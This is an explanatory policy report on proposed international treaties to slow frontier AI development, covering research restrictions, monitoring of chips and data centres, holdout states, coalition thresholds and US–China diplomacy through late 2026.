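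Citations are also an imperfect guide to who could help a holdout. They build up over a career and understate the expertise of company employees who publish little but hold much of the knowledge behind current models. American companies have built every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023, so most people with recent frontier experience probably work for those companies, in the United States or in offices abroad such as Google DeepMind's in London.

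Researchers can matter as much as chips. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of compute and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. A holdout with chips but little experience could face the same problem, and might solve it by recruiting a small group of researchers.

Recruits would save their new employers compute because they know which experiments failed. If finding a recipe takes nine times as much compute as the final training run, a team that already knew the recipe could avoid up to nine-tenths of the total. It would still need enough chips for the final run, so the most worrying destinations are countries that already have many chips, such as the United Arab Emirates, and countries whose residents can rent them.

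### What restrictions on research would demand

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, proposes barring member states' citizens and companies from funding, teaching, publishing or otherwise supporting banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a holdout state to continue such research would risk arrest. Members would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to holdout states, and would pay former AI developers to do safer research, making them more expensive to hire away.

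A law of this kind would bind the citizens of the states that adopted it. If an Indian or French employee of an American company went home, the United States could threaten arrest on a later trip, but only India or France could forbid the work there. To keep leading foreign researchers from resuming restricted work after they return home, a slowdown would need to include their home countries, and those countries would need such laws too.

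The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of those relevant to frontier development, with a low estimate in the thousands if only the technical staff of frontier companies are counted. Scher also guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its former level, as investors withdrew and most people obeyed the law. If 20,000 people do such work today, the equivalent of 200 to 2,000 would remain. They might make slow progress if they were scattered, but might form a serious programme if one government gathered them.

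Scher's study sets out 28 ways to check that states were keeping to such restrictions:

- To find secret projects, Scher puts most weight on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. One precedent is the American securities regulator's programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Known AI companies could accept resident inspectors, as American nuclear power plants have since 1978, and let software scan their code for forbidden experiments.
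- Inspectors could review training on large, monitored clusters and reject any run that used an unfamiliar method. A team could then still invent something in secret but would struggle to use it at scale.

Unknown data centres are the weak point. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and inspectors could not stop a team from using hidden chips to develop a method and then train a model. Many tools for monitoring chip use also need years of development or depend on almost complete coverage, but whistleblower schemes and interviews could begin sooner.

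Limits on human researchers would be less useful if AI could do research. A government can question a scientist, but a copied model running on a few hidden chips is much harder to notice. Scher suggests preventing such models from being built, for example by limiting code to 5% of the training data. If they already exist when the slowdown begins, the priority would be to stop them from spreading, most obviously through open-weight releases.

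### The dispute over open publication

Plan A, the proposed American-Chinese agreement, would require companies to make their research ideas public while governments monitored the large computing clusters. The agreement would hold back new methods and let most progress come from additional compute.

A critic in the forum discussion of the plan argues that it leaves out the most effective way to slow AI, which is to restrict the publication of research. Researchers free to publish might discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and everyone would learn of it at once. The critic would penalise people for sharing such discoveries, and points out that the United States has long restricted publication on military radar and nuclear weapons.

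In the plan's scenario, a new method would reach any covert project immediately, and nobody could take it back. The plan accepts this danger but expects openness to reduce racing, because a company gains less from a discovery it cannot keep to itself. It also calls for regulators to steer companies towards improvements that don't spread easily, such as methods that work only at large scale.

A co-author from the AI Futures Project adds that limits on what researchers may discuss would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the companies' claims about safety. Another commenter objects to secrecy because, if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the critic suggests, both governments would learn of an efficient method and either could use it secretly. The critic replies that it is better for two governments to have the method than for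 everyone to have it, but thinks human extinction would probably follow within three years anyway.

The disagreement is about how likely it is that someone will find a method that works on a few chips. One participant estimates that about 90% of past progress depended on scale, in line with Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. If future progress is similar, publication would mostly help countries with large clusters, which a slowdown has to include anyway. If someone does find such a method, Plan A's openness would give nearly every country access to it at once, whereas secrecy might confine it to two countries for a time.

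Secrecy could also bring in new competitors. The critic concedes that foreign powers would have more reason to invest in their own research if the US government kept research from them. Another participant would rather let methods improve while severely restricting the supply of compute, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That approach depends more on the states that make chips than on those that train researchers.

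### What research restrictions would cost science

The draft treaty's duties cover teaching and publishing, which most scientists regard as ordinary parts of their job. Some of Scher's options would also put monitoring software on researchers' computers, require approval before publication, or have police pose as recruiters for illegal projects. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression and surveillance, and that even well-meaning officials might block harmless work.

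Limits on chips mostly affect companies with large clusters, but a ban on all research useful to frontier AI could affect a university laboratory with one eight-chip machine. It would be hard to decide what to ban, because people often can't predict what research will lead to. Negotiators might therefore have to choose between banning a good deal of harmless work and allowing some of the discoveries the ban was meant to prevent.

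A small version of this argument arose in June 2026 over Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company had set to switch users to a weaker model when they used it to develop frontier AI. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed instead that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier work, but everyone else should be able to. Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed to make it visible to users, according to Fortune (2026).

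Governments that protect academic freedom would probably find research bans harder to accept than chip inspections. Some states might join the chip controls and refuse the rest.

### Whether know-how calls for more members than chips

In the first year or two of a slowdown, models, methods and researchers that cross borders probably don't increase the number of jurisdictions it needs to include. The United States and China produce most of the new methods, the best open-weight models and the strongest models to distil from, and a slowdown of that length needs both countries anyway. A researcher who leaves for a country without chips can't train a frontier model there unless someone rents them compute. The countries that could put a departing researcher to work soonest are mostly those that host chips, which chip controls must already cover.

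In a longer slowdown, more countries would need research restrictions than would need chip inspections. If training costs fell threefold a year, seven countries would have enough publicly known or licensed chips by the third year to complete the reference run in a hundred days. But researchers can do useful work on eight H100s, which cost about $400,000 including their share of a data centre. Research restrictions would therefore have to cover nearly every country with capable AI researchers, including the home countries of those now working in the United States.

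Leaving out one of those countries would do less harm than leaving out a country with a large cluster. Its researchers could reduce the compute everyone needs for training, but they could not build a frontier model until their own chips were enough to train one. MIRI's team thinks a holdout with little compute would need many years of research to offset the members' advantage in chips, but that estimate assumes human researchers. If the holdout had a copy of a model that could do the research, scientists' home countries would matter less, and members would have to find small clusters much sooner.

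## Whom the existing proposals include, and how they treat the rest

Draft agreements to slow or halt frontier AI differ on which countries should start one. Some begin with the United States and China, because those two build the strongest models. Another begins with countries that have little chance of building such models and fear the consequences of a race between the United States and China. The choice of founders affects what an agreement can offer other countries and what it can threaten them with.

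### Who would start

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led jointly by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing Executive Council. Other states with power over AI development could join the council later. The treaty itself would be open to every country, and Scher and colleagues want all of them to join. They keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, which it would have to do often if better methods kept making small training runs more capable.

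The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24. An owner who obeyed the chip limit could therefore evade the approval rule within weeks, but would need years to break the ban without pooling chips with other owners.

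Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, also starts with a deal between the United States and China. It lets legal compute keep growing and gives a share of it to middle powers that join. Starting with two countries makes sense if the next developer is about two years behind, because the United States and China would have that long to bring other countries in.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a wider starting group, in which China and all 32 NATO members sign a cap on training compute while some states with much weaker AI development stay out. Finke expects that signatories would press everyone else to join, and that every state able to host frontier development would probably join. The scenario includes some holdouts to test whether the agreement could survive without them.

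NATO is a military alliance, however, and its membership is a poor match for the AI supply chain. It includes France, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands but leaves out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, on which chipmaking depends. It also leaves out the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, whose known or licensed chips could complete the reference run in four months to a little over a year. Finke's holdouts might be weak in research and still have enough chips.

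Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, proposed in 2025, would give states that want advanced chips a reason to join. A state could import the chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Belfield models the agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. The states that supply the chips would have to be among the founders, since no one else could withhold them. China would feel less pressure than most to join, because by 2028 its own factories could make enough chips for several reference runs a year.

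Another draft agreement starts without either superpower. Its reasoning is that middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor make the leaders stop, so their usual option is to ally with one superpower and hope that it respects their independence after it wins. Under the draft, they would instead band together to deter everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The draft takes its inspection rules from a treaty such as Scher and colleagues' and adds ways to push other countries to accept them. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population.

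| Proposal | Founders | Main restriction | Reason for others to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Training runs, chips and research | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| Plan A | United States and China | New methods, with compute monitored | A share of the compute |
| Finke | NATO and China | Training compute | Pressure from the signatories |
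| Secure Chips Agreement | Supplier states | Chip imports by states without certified rules | The right to buy chips |
| Middle-power agreement | States with 20% of GDP and population | Dangerous AI research and development | Trade with the members |

### Which groups meet the 20% thresholds

In 2025, 20% of world GDP was about $23 trillion, and 20% of the world's population was about 1.6 billion people. The next table applies both thresholds to several possible groups, using rounded figures for GDP at market exchange rates. The last column lists the chipmaking equipment each group could withhold from everyone else.

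| Group | Share of GDP | Share of population | Meets both? | Equipment it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% | No | EUV machines |
| European Union and India | 22% | 23% | Yes | EUV machines |
| European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No | EUV and the best DUV machines |
| India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Britain, France, Italy, Spain, Canada and Australia | 22% | 29% | Yes | Neither |
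| Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea | 11% | 4% | No | EUV and the best DUV machines |

Rich countries easily pass the GDP threshold but fall far short of the population threshold. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, so the simplest way to pass both is to combine it with the European Union. A coalition could pass both without India or China, but it would need many more members. For example, the European Union could join with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Mexico.

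Meeting both thresholds doesn't guarantee any control over chips. The ten-country group in the table meets them but could not stop any of the production steps that AI chips depend on. The five supplier states could withhold the most important machines and nearly all leading-edge fabrication, even though they meet neither threshold. If the founders wanted power over chips as well as trade, they could add a third condition: for at least one essential production step, the members must include every state whose firms can carry it out. The Netherlands would satisfy this condition by itself, because only ASML makes EUV machines.

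A coalition would have little power over the machines and chips already in use, even if it included the Netherlands. The American government could retaliate by withholding the light source that ASML's machines need. That would hurt the Netherlands, but it would also stop production of the machines, which is one of the coalition's aims.

The thresholds make more sense as a measure of economic weight. A group with a fifth of world GDP could do real damage by restricting trade, and a group with a fifth of the world's people could claim to speak for more than a few rich countries. They also protect early signatories, because none would have to confront a superpower until enough others had committed to do the same.

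### What members would get

A country with no frontier developer would give up little by joining most of these agreements. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, its people could keep using existing AI models, and its companies could build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The country would lose the option of developing frontier AI later, and the draft offers security and access to AI infrastructure in return.

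Members could have access to infrastructure without owning it, by using computers at monitored sites in other countries, and the founders could cut off a member that broke the rules. Plan A's compute shares might be a stronger incentive, but they could be more dangerous if members received them as chips on their own territory. If one country held 1% of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents and seized them when the agreement collapsed, it could complete the reference run in about a week.

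Belfield's agreement has the same weakness, because a certified government could import chips and later abandon the rules that qualified it to buy them. This has happened with nuclear technology. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, Finke notes, but its position did not reverse the withdrawal.

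All these inducements lose value if someone outside the agreement offers the same thing with fewer conditions. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. If China stayed out of a slowdown, some of those countries might prefer Chinese models and computing to an agreement that limited what they could build. They would have no comparable alternative if China were a founding member. This is a reason to bring China in early, regardless of how soon its own developers could catch up.

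### What holdouts would face

Scher and colleagues would first penalize holdouts by denying them AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If that failed, members could use diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans.

The middle-power draft goes further from the start, because its members would also restrict imports of AI services from non-members. American companies could then lose customers in every member state, even if none of those states made chips. If a country crossed agreed red lines in AI research, all the members would tighten penalties together, from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation.

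Trade penalties of this kind have worked before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with non-members, and every country eventually joined. But companies had affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. A government that thought frontier AI would bring it wealth or military power would have no obvious substitute.

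Sanctions also take time. The Emirates could complete the reference run in a little over four months on chips licensed by late 2025, while a trade embargo might need years to change a government's policy. Members would get more warning if a holdout first had to buy the chips, so penalties for acquiring a large cluster would be more useful than penalties for training a model on it.

### Whether a holdout must sign

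Scher and colleagues think a halt must cover every country but doesn't need every country's consent. They expect a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work enough to make it harmless.

Denying chips to a holdout is enough if it cannot make its own and has too few to exceed the cap. If the cap is set at the reference run and methods do not improve, a holdout with up to 40,000 H100-equivalents could not exceed it in a one-year slowdown, and most countries have far fewer. Under Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP, the limit falls to about 80. Many universities and ordinary companies already own that many, so an export ban would come too late, and members would need the holdout's government to let inspectors into its territory.

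Members could tolerate some small violations of a cap that low while they negotiated, as long as methods were not improving too quickly.

Some countries could accept limits without joining a treaty. The American licences that let G42 and Humain buy chips in 2025 came with security and reporting conditions. The United States could add a cap on training runs to such licences, and a Gulf government might find that easier to accept than a treaty run by Washington and Beijing. However, a licence binds only the buyer and covers only the chips sold under it.

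Holdouts that don't accept inspection make monitoring more expensive. Members can enter one another's data centres, but they have to watch these holdouts through satellite images, electricity use, sales records and spies. A member that wanted to cheat could also keep chips in such a holdout. In Gan's model, the United States and China never sign if monitoring costs twice as much as assumed. The model includes only those two countries, so it leaves out the cost of monitoring holdouts.

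Most non-members would need little monitoring because few countries have suitable data centres. Members could focus on states with many chips and track new chip sales to the rest. Scher and colleagues propose combining this tracking with mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They reject a purely voluntary chip count, even among members, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

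### Leaving because a holdout has caught up

A holdout can end an agreement without attacking it or cheating, because some members will want to resume their own development if the holdout comes close to overtaking them. Finke would let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

The notice period is meant to free members to resume in time to stay ahead if a distant holdout buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier site takes 12 months, but one frontier facility was ready in about four, and Finke uses the shorter figure. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, though about 28% of the 86 international agreements in one study had shorter notice periods.

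This scenario assumes that the holdout still has to build its data centre, but a country with working chips could start training at once. If a member gave notice on the day the Emirates began the reference run, the four-month notice period would end at about the same time as the run. Once the first part of Stargate UAE opens, the run would take only two months, so it would finish well before the notice period ended.

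Shortening the four-month period would create another problem, since any member could use the same clause to restart the race. Four months is already too short to build a large data centre in any of the countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared, so the other members would have to respond with the chips they had.

Leaving out an exit clause would not necessarily solve this. International law sometimes allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change in circumstances. Finke thinks it could count as such a change if a non-signatory gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. If so, the members could anticipate the danger and state in the treaty how they would respond.

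Finke's preferred agreement would run for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to work out the conditions under which development could safely continue. Holdouts could wait for the end date, and developers inside the agreement would have time to prepare for a rush when it ends. A fixed term may still attract more governments than a halt with no end date, because they would know how long they were committing for.

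### Pressure on members and the danger of war

A coalition of middle powers would be vulnerable to threats against one member at a time. The United States could threaten a country's chip supply or military protection, and China could threaten its exports or rare earth supply. According to the middle-power draft, however, the members would act together, so a superpower could not easily single one out for retaliation.

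That helps more after the agreement takes effect than before. While the coalition is forming, each government decides for itself whether to join, and a superpower may need to change only one government's mind. If India left a coalition with the European Union, the members' share of the world's population would fall from 23% to 5%. A larger coalition could lose a member and stay above both thresholds, but it would take longer to assemble.

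The dispute over ASML is mixed evidence of how a middle power would behave under such pressure, because the Dutch government has publicly defied the United States while preparing for it to prevail. The Dutch were also defending their own trade, whereas a government asked to restrict the superpowers' AI would have to risk its trade for a benefit the whole world would share.

Economic pressure would also be least effective when it mattered most. The middle-power draft acknowledges that a superpower might accept enormous temporary losses if it believed superintelligence was close and would bring lasting victory. The draft therefore calls for the coalition to form early, while diplomacy and trade might still be enough.

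They also include force as a last resort. Members would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence. This would stretch existing law, because the United Nations Charter recognises self-defence when an armed attack occurs. Governments have long disputed whether the right also covers attacks that have yet to happen, and training a model is even less like an ordinary attack than those are.

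Scher and colleagues are less specific, but they too would let members go beyond sanctions to disrupt a project heading towards superintelligence. They compare this with past interventions to stop violations of arms control agreements.

An attack on a data centre could start the kind of war that an agreement is meant to prevent, especially if the country attacked had nuclear weapons. A coalition of middle powers could hardly make a credible threat of force against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues' coalition could make a more credible threat against a small holdout, but not against one of its own two leaders if that leader broke the agreement.

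Supporters of these drafts have two replies. First, the middle-power plan calls for announcing red lines and penalties in advance, so that nobody crosses a line by accident. Second, an unrestricted race could also lead to war, because a country that expected AI to make its nuclear deterrent useless might attack before that happened. Neither reply removes the risk, but the second means that a fair comparison has to include the risk of war without an agreement.

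The faster a violator could move, the more often members would have to choose between force and surrender. If members destroyed existing AI chips and closed the chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave plenty of time for sanctions. Scher and colleagues considered this but chose to keep the chips under monitoring so that people could go on using existing AI. That makes the treaty easier to accept, but it leaves less time to stop a government that expels the inspectors.

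### Whether the founders would accept the terms

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under their treaty. They also expect costs to industry and financial markets, and warn that inspections could expose sensitive information. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses, but that won't persuade a government that thinks the chance is much lower.

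China has different reasons to hesitate, since it would have to let inspectors into its data centres while its best models were still months behind the American ones. But a halt would stop the United States from using its much larger stock of chips to pull further ahead, and the Executive Council would give China equal status as a founder.

Amodei's plan would coordinate the democracies first and approach China later. That order might make the plan easier to begin but harder for China to join, because equal status seems to matter to the Chinese government. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that China wants an equal seat when countries set standards for AI. In September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman sharply criticised Amodei's essay, which describes a race between democracies and authoritarian governments.

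Middle powers would have reason to object to a council of two, because the United States and China could change the rules for everyone, including countries that had given up their own AI ambitions. Opponents of the Non-Proliferation Treaty make a similar complaint about the five states it allows to keep nuclear weapons. A halt would be fairer than the treaty in one respect, because the council's members would have to obey the same cap as everyone else. Plan A is harder to defend on this point if its compute shares leave the two founders with most of the chips.

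Scher and colleagues accept that neither superpower was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They propose reaching one in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and make each country's work more visible to the other.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government has accepted an international limit on training frontier models. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, and what they have agreed to so far resembles the first stage that Scher and colleagues describe.

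*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments confirmed the agreement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

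The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet did not define what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position would rule out a treaty with a governing council and international inspectors.

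Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on November 10 that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They did not commit to slowing development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Shared testing methods could help later, since a slowdown based on capabilities would need tests that both governments trusted.

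After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), comes only from the American side. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so either country could comply with it while training models of any size.

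Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead over China. In the same week, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Neither country signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that French president Emmanuel Macron put forward on November 9, 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states among the signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

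The signatories promised to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models, share information about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The developers also committed to being able to shut down their models, including during training. A pause would require this ability, but the declaration gives no government the power to order a shutdown. It also sets no cap on training, creates no right of inspection and has no penalties for companies or countries that ignore it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration has no means of enforcement.

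The nine states have about 14% of world GDP and 4% of the world's population, so they would not meet the middle-power draft's thresholds. But the group includes the Netherlands and Japan, which could together stop sales of EUV machines and the best DUV machines. It also includes France, home of the developer most likely to come next after those in the United States and China. If these governments wanted to restrict frontier AI, they would have more influence than their size suggests.

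Other agreements among governments are about competition with China. Pax Silica brings together most of the supplier states outside China but does not oblige them to restrict chips. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. Officials who work together on such agreements could learn to coordinate the export controls a slowdown would need. But if the same group ran a chip cut-off, Chinese officials would have good reason to see it as another attempt to hold China back.
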